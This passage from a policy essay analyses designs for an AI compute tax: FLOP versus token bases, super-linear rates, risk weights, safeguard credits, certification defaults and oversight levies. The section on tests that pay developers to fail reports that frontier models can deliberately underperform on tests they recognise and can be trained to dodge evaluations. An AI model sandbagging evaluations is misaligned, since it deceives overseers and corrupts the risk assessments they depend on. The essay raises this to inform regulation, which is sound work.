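Pistillo and Villalobos would in effect multiply the student model's compute by up to ten. This is reasonable for deciding whether to review a model, but if the tax were based on the multiplied figure, a $10 million bill could become $100 million to account for a saving that the student may not have achieved. It is also hard to identify the teacher model. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but this could come from AI-written text on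 the web.

Developers can also use one model's output to train the next. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to write training data for its successor, o3. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar process. It used extra computation to search through possible moves, trained on the results until it could choose nearly as well without the search, and then repeated the cycle. After 29 million games against itself, it was far better than any human, and it played like a professional even with the search switched off. It is unclear whether the method would improve language models as much.

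When developers train models on the output of earlier models, there is no fixed line between training and inference. The FLOP a model uses to answer a customer in March are inference, but if the developer trains on that answer in June, those FLOP have also helped to make the next model. A tax office would have to find out what happened to the text as well as count operations.

### Experiments and failed runs

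Developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of those runs. The last column shows how much a tax bill would grow if the law counted all R&D compute instead of only final training runs, assuming a dollar buys the same number of FLOP in either use.

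| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Increase in the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4-fold |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1-fold |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4-fold |

The true increases are probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models. Without that estimate, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent.

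A run that fails and leaves no usable model does almost no direct harm, so a tax based strictly on direct harm would exempt it. But exempting experiments would reward developers for labelling other runs as experiments. A company could train a capable model, keep it for internal use and pay no tax, even though somebody could still steal the model or the company could lose control of it. Developers also use experiments to find methods that make the next final run more powerful. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can skip some of this work by copying what succeeded, so a tax on all R&D compute might fall hardest on pioneers. However, they looked at only three companies, which is too few to tell.

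A drawback of counting all FLOP is that the tax also falls on experiments on making models safer. I expect most governments would count them anyway, because an auditor can check how long chips ran much more easily than why they ran.

### Taxing all AI compute

The simplest way to stop companies moving computation out of the taxed category is to tax all computation. In the example of the two models, extending the tax of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP to inference raises the price of a long-reasoned answer from 70 cents to $1.70. The large model is then cheaper at about a billion answers or more, as it was without any tax.

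Faivre and Cen describe a tax on purchases of data-centre compute, which would cover both training and inference. Large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. To prevent this, the tax would also have to cover internal use. It would then have to be charged per unit of compute rather than as a percentage of the price, because a company that uses its own chips pays no price for the compute.

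They also warn that a broad base, such as all cloud computing, may sweep in unrelated activity, though it would be easier to administer. Such a base would include a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, a tax on all of OpenAI's compute would cover 20 FLOP for every one in a final run. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

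If a fraction p of all compute does the same harm per FLOP, the rest does none, and every use responds equally to the price, a uniform tax achieves a fraction p of the ideal gain, because 1/(1 + CV²) simplifies to p. Even if every FLOP at those five developers were equally dangerous, a tax on all AI compute would achieve less than half of the ideal gain. If only a twentieth of the compute did harm, it would achieve 5 percent.

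FLOP are also a poor measure of how much work models do once they are running, because memory and the links between chips limit inference too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Taxing tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on inference, the use of a model, at the point of sale. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company owes 10 cents. They would exempt sales to other businesses to avoid discouraging investment in AI. They propose the tax to replace lost revenue and soften the effects of automation, not to prevent misuse, but their comparison with a FLOP tax is relevant to both aims.

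They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, using F FLOP. Its developer then improves it so that the same 1,000 tokens take F/2. The code replaces just as much human work, but a FLOP tax falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. The same argument applies to harm, since 1,000 tokens of working attack code are just as dangerous when they take less computation to produce. But the argument only works for a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price, so if the developer passes on its savings by halving the price, their tax halves too.

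Tokens are harder to audit than FLOP. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a company could under-report the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. Under one proposal for taxing tokens, cloud providers would check the counts, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback and an inspection of the company's systems as a last resort. The first two methods still need research.

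The worse problem for a tax on danger is that some AI activity involves no sale. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax misses upstream training, and that companies might redirect work to computing that bypasses the taxed services. A developer has paid no token tax on a model stolen before its release, and criminals who download a model and run it on their own machines pay none either. Irwin and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest researching registers of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. They would also welcome a combination of token and FLOP taxes, which could cover both training and paid use but would still miss most downloaded models.

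### Taxing every kind of training

A government could exempt inference and tax every training run, including the small runs that other companies use to adapt a finished model. Faivre and Cen object that almost all companies building on someone else's model need to train it further for their purpose. A tax might push them towards unmodified models that do the job less well.

At the illustrative rate, the tax itself would rarely deter anyone from training an existing model further. A hospital that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP and owes $420, which may be less than the cost of filling in the return. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that compute thresholds count further training only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. Applied to the tax, this rule would exempt the hospital. It would also exempt the very short runs that remove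 a model's safeguards, but the tax on those would be less than a dollar, too little to prevent them.

### Moving abroad

When a carbon tax drives a steelworks abroad, its emissions continue there. Economists call this carbon leakage, and the government can respond by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making the steel. Faivre and Cen expect data-centre taxes to move computation abroad similarly unless governments coordinate, but no goods pass through customs when a foreign model answers questions over the internet. A token tax charged where the customer lives would still cover those answers, but not the training of the model.

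## Correcting the tax with risk weights and rising rates

A government could charge more per FLOP for dangerous models, for large runs or in later years, or give money back to developers with good safeguards. Each of these changes fixes one fault of a flat tax, which charges the same amount for every FLOP, but most of them require the government to know more than the number of FLOP used.

### Two rates for three uses

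In the earlier example, three uses of an input did $1, $2 and $9 of harm per unit. The ideal taxes gained $43, and the best single rate, $4, gained $24. Suppose the government can sort the uses into only two classes, and charges $1.50 per unit in the low-harm class and $9 in the high-harm class.

| Harm per unit | Gain with the right classes | Gain if the second and third uses swap classes |
|---|---|---|
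| $1 | $0.375 | $0.375 |
| $2 | $1.875 | −$22.50 |
| $9 | $40.50 | $12.375 |
| Total | $42.75 | −$9.75 |

The tax achieves 99 percent of the ideal gain when the classes are right, even though the government never learns that the second use is twice as harmful as the first. If the classes are swapped, society is worse off than with no tax.

The two rates do better on average than the flat $4 if the chance of this mix-up is below about 36 percent. A government that knows it makes such mistakes should move the rates closer together. If it mixes up the two uses one time in three, the best rates are $2.67 and $6.67, which give an expected gain of $29.33, compared with $25.25 for the original rates.

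### Christoph's risk weights

Christoph would require developers to hold permits for the compute in high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier on the number of permits per unit of compute, and developers that showed strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer. The same multiplier, or risk weight, works in a tax:

tax = rate per FLOP × risk weight × FLOP

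At the illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, a developer owes $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP with a risk weight of 1 and $50 million with a weight of 0.5. The developer would spend up to $50 million on safeguards that earned the lower weight.

Christoph argues that regulating capabilities involves subjective judgement, while compute is a physical quantity that outsiders can verify, much like carbon at the smokestack. But metering compute is more like weighing fuel, because it measures an input that must still be converted into an estimate of harm. A fixed factor of 44/12 converts carbon to CO2. Christoph's scheme uses a risk weight instead, which depends on the same judgements about models that metering was supposed to avoid.

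Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits used alongside evaluations and incident reports. That is reasonable, but the article's claim that imperfect pricing is better than none is too strong, as the swapped classes show.

The article also draws on banking, where regulators make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies this idea to AI models that companies use internally. Each model's score is its effective training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1. The first measures the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and the second measures its reach relative to the most widely deployed system. A model with factors of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 20 times as high as one with the same effective compute and factors of 0.2 and 0.1.

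Mehta would use the score to decide how much testing and isolation a model needs, and calls it an estimate. Two features of the score would improve a tax. Officials would score a model again whenever its reach changed, so a developer that later connected it to more systems would pay more. A minimum value for reach would also keep a very capable model in a sealed test environment from counting as harmless. The relative scale is less suitable for a tax, because a model's score would fall when a competitor deployed a more autonomous model, even though the first model was no safer.

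### Charging large runs more per FLOP

A rising rate can be applied without evaluating models. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, argues that the biggest danger comes from training that scales too far, and would tax training runs "in super-linear fashion", so the tax grows faster than the size of the run. This would push companies towards smaller models for everyday work. Unlike a flat tax, it would also charge less for ten middling models than for one powerful model trained with the same total compute.

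| Tax grows with | One run of 10^26 FLOP | Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $100 million | $100 million |
| Compute to the power 1.5 | $316 million | $100 million |
| Compute squared | $1 billion | $100 million |

The difference between the columns is also what a developer could save by splitting a run. The developer could train one model in ten stages, each continuing from the last, and declare them as ten small runs. Under the squared schedule, this would save $900 million.

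To prevent that, the law could add up all the compute that has gone into a model and charge each stage for the amount it adds to the total tax. The law would then have to define a new model. Sammet and Wale suggest that a model is new only if its parameters start out random or all equal, so that altering one parameter of a finished model doesn't reset the compute count.

Under this definition, a company that adds 10^24 FLOP of training to somebody else's 10^26 FLOP model would owe $20.1 million, about 200 times the tax on training a new model with 10^24 FLOP. That is right only if the extra training adds about 200 times as much risk as training the new model would.

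Developers might also train separate small models and combine them, as a reader of Sammet and Wale suggested. Someone who replied doubted this would work for the most advanced systems, because a model probably has to be large during training to learn very complex functions. Mowshowitz expects developers to dodge a training tax "in ways that we are likely to prefer". That would be true if they trained smaller models, but not if they merely reported one large run as several small ones.

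It is also unclear whether the rate should rise at all, because nobody has measured whether harm grows faster than compute.

A steep schedule also magnifies errors. Sammet and Wale imagine a $1 trillion fee on a model just large enough to be dangerous, followed by a discovery that halves the size required. A fee proportional to size would then fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a fee on a sharply rising schedule might fall by a factor of a million.

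Gains in algorithmic efficiency have the same effect. After three years of threefold annual gains, the tax on a given capability falls from $1 million to about $37,000 at a flat rate and to about $1,400 under the squared schedule.

### Multiplying parameters by data

Sammet and Wale's own proposal from 2023 is a tax on data. They point out that a flat fee per byte would make it very expensive to count the most common English words on the internet, which endangers nobody, so they include the size of the model as well. Leaving out an exemption for small models, their preferred version is:

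tax = a × parameters × bytes of new training data

The price *a* depends on the type of data. The paper's example sets *a* so that ChatGPT, which according to the paper has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion. The price is then about 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars. A small model that detects skin cancer from images would owe very little.

This is nearly a compute tax, because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. If a token averages four bytes, the price comes to about $85 per 10^18 FLOP. Because the formula is proportional, a developer gains nothing by training on the data in smaller chunks.

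Bytes are harder to define than FLOP, though. For GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, Faivre and Cen give a dataset of about 240 billion unique tokens, or roughly 1 terabyte. At that size, the tax would be $21 million instead of $1 billion. A developer could also train on the same text four times, using four times as much compute without enlarging the dataset.

The most useful part of the formula is the separate price for each type of data, which can serve as a risk weight that officials set before training starts. Sammet and Wale mention a lower price for images because they take up more bytes than text, but a government could also set higher prices for more dangerous data. If genetic sequences carried a weight of 10, the tax on Evo 2 would rise from $2.2 million to $22 million. Weights based on data type would still miss a lot of the variation in risk. The filtered and unfiltered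 models in *Deep Ignorance* both trained on text, but the filtered one learned much less about dangerous biology.

### Raising the rate every year

A tax rate indexed to effective compute would rise each year in line with algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of the annual efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, and even a rate based on the correct average would be wrong for most developers.

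Suppose the tax rate is indexed to an assumed threefold gain in efficiency each year, so it rises ninefold in two years. A developer whose methods improved fivefold a year then needs a 25th as much compute for the same capability and pays 36 percent of the original tax, while one whose methods improved 1.5-fold a year pays four times the original tax. Indexing also doesn't reduce the reward for efficiency. One developer's discovery barely changes the index, so that developer's tax bill falls as much as before.

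An agency could measure the erosion instead of forecasting it. Each year it would record the least compute that any developer had used to train a model that passed a fixed test of some dangerous ability, then set the rate so that the tax on this minimum run stayed constant. If the minimum fell from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the rate would rise fivefold. The agency would need honest figures from developers, including foreign ones, and its rate could be badly out of date before the next revision. Mehta would base safety requirements on data from the latest few weeks to few quarters, but most legislatures take longer than that to change a tax. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that even a regulator with the power to update compute-based rules would find it difficult to do so.

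Another of Sammet and Wale's readers suggested avoiding efficiency estimates by taxing only models with at least, say, 30 percent as many parameters as the leading one. Applied to compute, this rule would quickly exempt old capabilities. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run the size of today's largest will be only 20 percent of the largest a year from now and owe no tax. This exemption makes sense if only the first models to reach a capability add risk, but not if the capability stays dangerous after it becomes cheap to train.

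### Credits for safeguards

A compute tax could give credits for safeguards, as a carbon tax can for captured CO2. If a hosted service stopped 95 percent of the people who tried to misuse a model, and harm fell in proportion, the model's developer would get back $95 million of a $100 million tax.

A power station can measure the carbon dioxide it pumps underground, but nobody can measure how many attacks an AI model's safeguards prevented. Someone who has the model's weights can also remove those safeguards with a short training run, even after the government has paid for them.

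The refund should therefore be paid slowly. Metcalf and Weisbach's deposit on car coolant works on this principle. Lemoine's *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy* studies a deposit and refund for carbon that would also reward the removal of past emissions, which ordinary emissions taxes generally don't do. An AI developer might deposit $100 million when it trained a model and receive $19 million a year for five years while the model stayed on its servers and passed its tests. A developer that published the weights would forfeit the remaining payments, so the tax would affect how it chose to release the model.

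A government might also exempt compute used for safety research. A model of competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) supports this exemption. When the developers are alike, a higher price for compute makes them safer only if performance scales faster than safety. Developers buy compute to improve both performance and safety, so a tax without the exemption makes safety more expensive too.

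An exemption for safety research would remove that drawback, but officials would have to decide which experiments qualified. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capabilities research. Legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. A developer that relabelled a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run as safety research would save $10 million.

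Credits could even backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports that subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors typically makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often makes everyone less safe. A credit that a developer has to earn with safeguards differs from such a subsidy, but it also lowers that developer's cost of competing.

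### Why count FLOP at all?

The main objection to risk weights is that a regulator who could measure danger well enough to set them would no longer need to tax compute. The algebra supports this. A perfect weight is a model's harm per FLOP divided by the average harm per FLOP. With the rate set at the average, the tax is:

average harm per FLOP × (model's harm per FLOP / average harm per FLOP) × FLOP = model's expected harm

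If each model's tax per FLOP is set to its expected harm per FLOP, the FLOP cancel out and the total tax equals the expected harm. The government could bill the developer for that harm directly, or require it to make the model safer, without measuring computation.

Weights can be useful even when they are far from perfect. The table compares a single rate with a scheme that puts the most dangerous tenth of all FLOP in a separate class, without mistakes. Its figures are based on the assumptions that harm per FLOP follows the lognormal pattern and that every use responds equally to the price.

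| Typical spread of harm per FLOP | Share of the ideal gain with one rate | Share with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 62% | 84% |
| Factor of 3 | 30% | 66% |
| Factor of 5 | 7.5% | 31% |

A regulator might be able to recognise the riskiest tenth of models without being able to put a dollar figure on any model's risk. Denmark's pesticide scores are a working example of rough weights.

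The other reply, which Vatn makes about fertilizer, is that measuring harm costs money. *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2022) describes a way to measure emissions only where doing so is worth the cost. Each company can either prove its emissions and pay tax on them or pay a default tax based on the average emissions of companies that haven't proved theirs. The cleanest companies prove their emissions first, which raises the average among the rest, so the default tax rises and more companies prove theirs.

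In the three-use example, the government starts with a default tax of $4 because it knows only the average harm. The $1 and $2 users prove their harm and pay less. The government then knows that the remaining user does $9 of harm, so it charges that user $9.

In slides from 2023, Cicala and colleagues applied the scheme to methane leaks from oil and gas wells, where about 15 percent of sites cause 70 percent of emissions. For wells drilled in the Permian Basin in 2019, a tax on emissions would gain about $1.2 billion, compared with about $60 million for a tax on output. Camera surveys to prove emissions cost around $1,000 a well, or $3 million for all 3,000 wells, which is far less than the added gain from taxing emissions.

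Companies can also spend too much on certification. If it costs $15 in the three-use example, the $1 and $2 users both choose it because it saves them more than that in tax. After subtracting $30 for the two certifications from the $43 gain, the country gains $13, compared with $24 under the flat tax. Cicala and colleagues would correct this with a fee for certifying. In their simulation of steel exports from Brazil to rich countries, a border tax at the average emission rate achieved 59 percent of the ideal gain. Certification without a fee achieved 58 percent, partly because the dirtiest mills could sell their steel in untaxed Brazil. A well-chosen fee raised the figure to 72 percent.

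For AI, this would mean a high default weight for untested models and a lower one for models whose developers paid for evaluations and passed. The government wouldn't have to examine every model itself. A tax may also be easier to introduce than direct regulation in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority and that a system for collecting and auditing taxes already exists.

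The case for correcting the tax with risk weights and rising rates is strongest when there are many moderately dangerous models. It is weak for the few companies at the frontier, because a regulator can examine them one by one and order them to fix any problems it finds. Even for farm inputs, Smith and Tomasi report that a tax is less efficient than standards if transaction costs are high enough.

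### Tests that pay developers to fail

Cicala and colleagues assume that a company can pretend to be dirtier than it is, but not cleaner. In AI evaluations, however, a model can appear safer than it is. A test for dangerous abilities can show that a model has one, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A developer could also train a model to refuse the test questions but answer almost everything else.

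Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a company might pass the formal test while barely changing the underlying risk. The incentive to do this is largest for the most dangerous models. In the three-use example, moving from the $9 class to the $1.50 class is worth about $111 to the most harmful user. If that user succeeds, everyone pays $1.50 and the total gain falls to $14.63, well below the $24 from a flat tax, which requires no testing.

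Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties, but the penalties would have to be very large to deter cheating. If a false weight saves a developer $90 million and audits catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $810 million on top of the unpaid tax.

Better access for testers would also help. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, adjusted for independence and access. As a placeholder, an hour with the model's weights and internals counts in full, and an hour with only the public interface counts as a fifth. A tax authority could reserve the lowest risk weights for models with, say, 1,000 adjusted hours, which independent testers could reach in 1,000 hours with full access or 5,000 with only the public interface. Requiring many hours of testing would make it harder for a dangerous model to get a low risk weight by accident,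 though it wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

### A levy to pay for inspectors

Compute is a much better base for a small charge that pays for oversight. Faivre and Cen argue that such a charge doesn't have to track marginal harm closely, and compare it to the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation.

The three-use example shows why errors matter less at a low rate. A tax of t on a use that does h of harm per unit produces a net gain whenever t is less than twice h. A 10-cent tax therefore produces a net gain even on the $1 use, and on a harmless use it would lose only half a cent. It would raise $5.97 from all three uses.

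New York has already adopted a levy with a compute threshold. From January 2027, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has at least $500 million in annual revenue must pay a pro rata share of the cost of the state's new AI oversight office, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office is part of the New York Department of Financial Services, which the companies it regulates already fund entirely. The law could face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

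A national levy could also be small. Faivre and Cen report that NIST requested $73 million for AI work in the 2027 fiscal year. If the runs covered by the levy added up to 10^27 FLOP a year, a charge of 7.3 cents per 10^18 FLOP would pay for all of that work and add about a tenth to the cost of renting the chips.

The tax would not pay for the spending that some economists think AI risk justifies. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that in most of the scenarios it models, a country could justify spending at least 1 percent of its GDP on the problem every year. Gan notes that Jones has also asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is roughly $300 billion. Raising that from 10^27 FLOP would require a tax of $300 per 10^18 FLOP, more than 400 times the price of the chips, and few developers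 would train anything at that rate.
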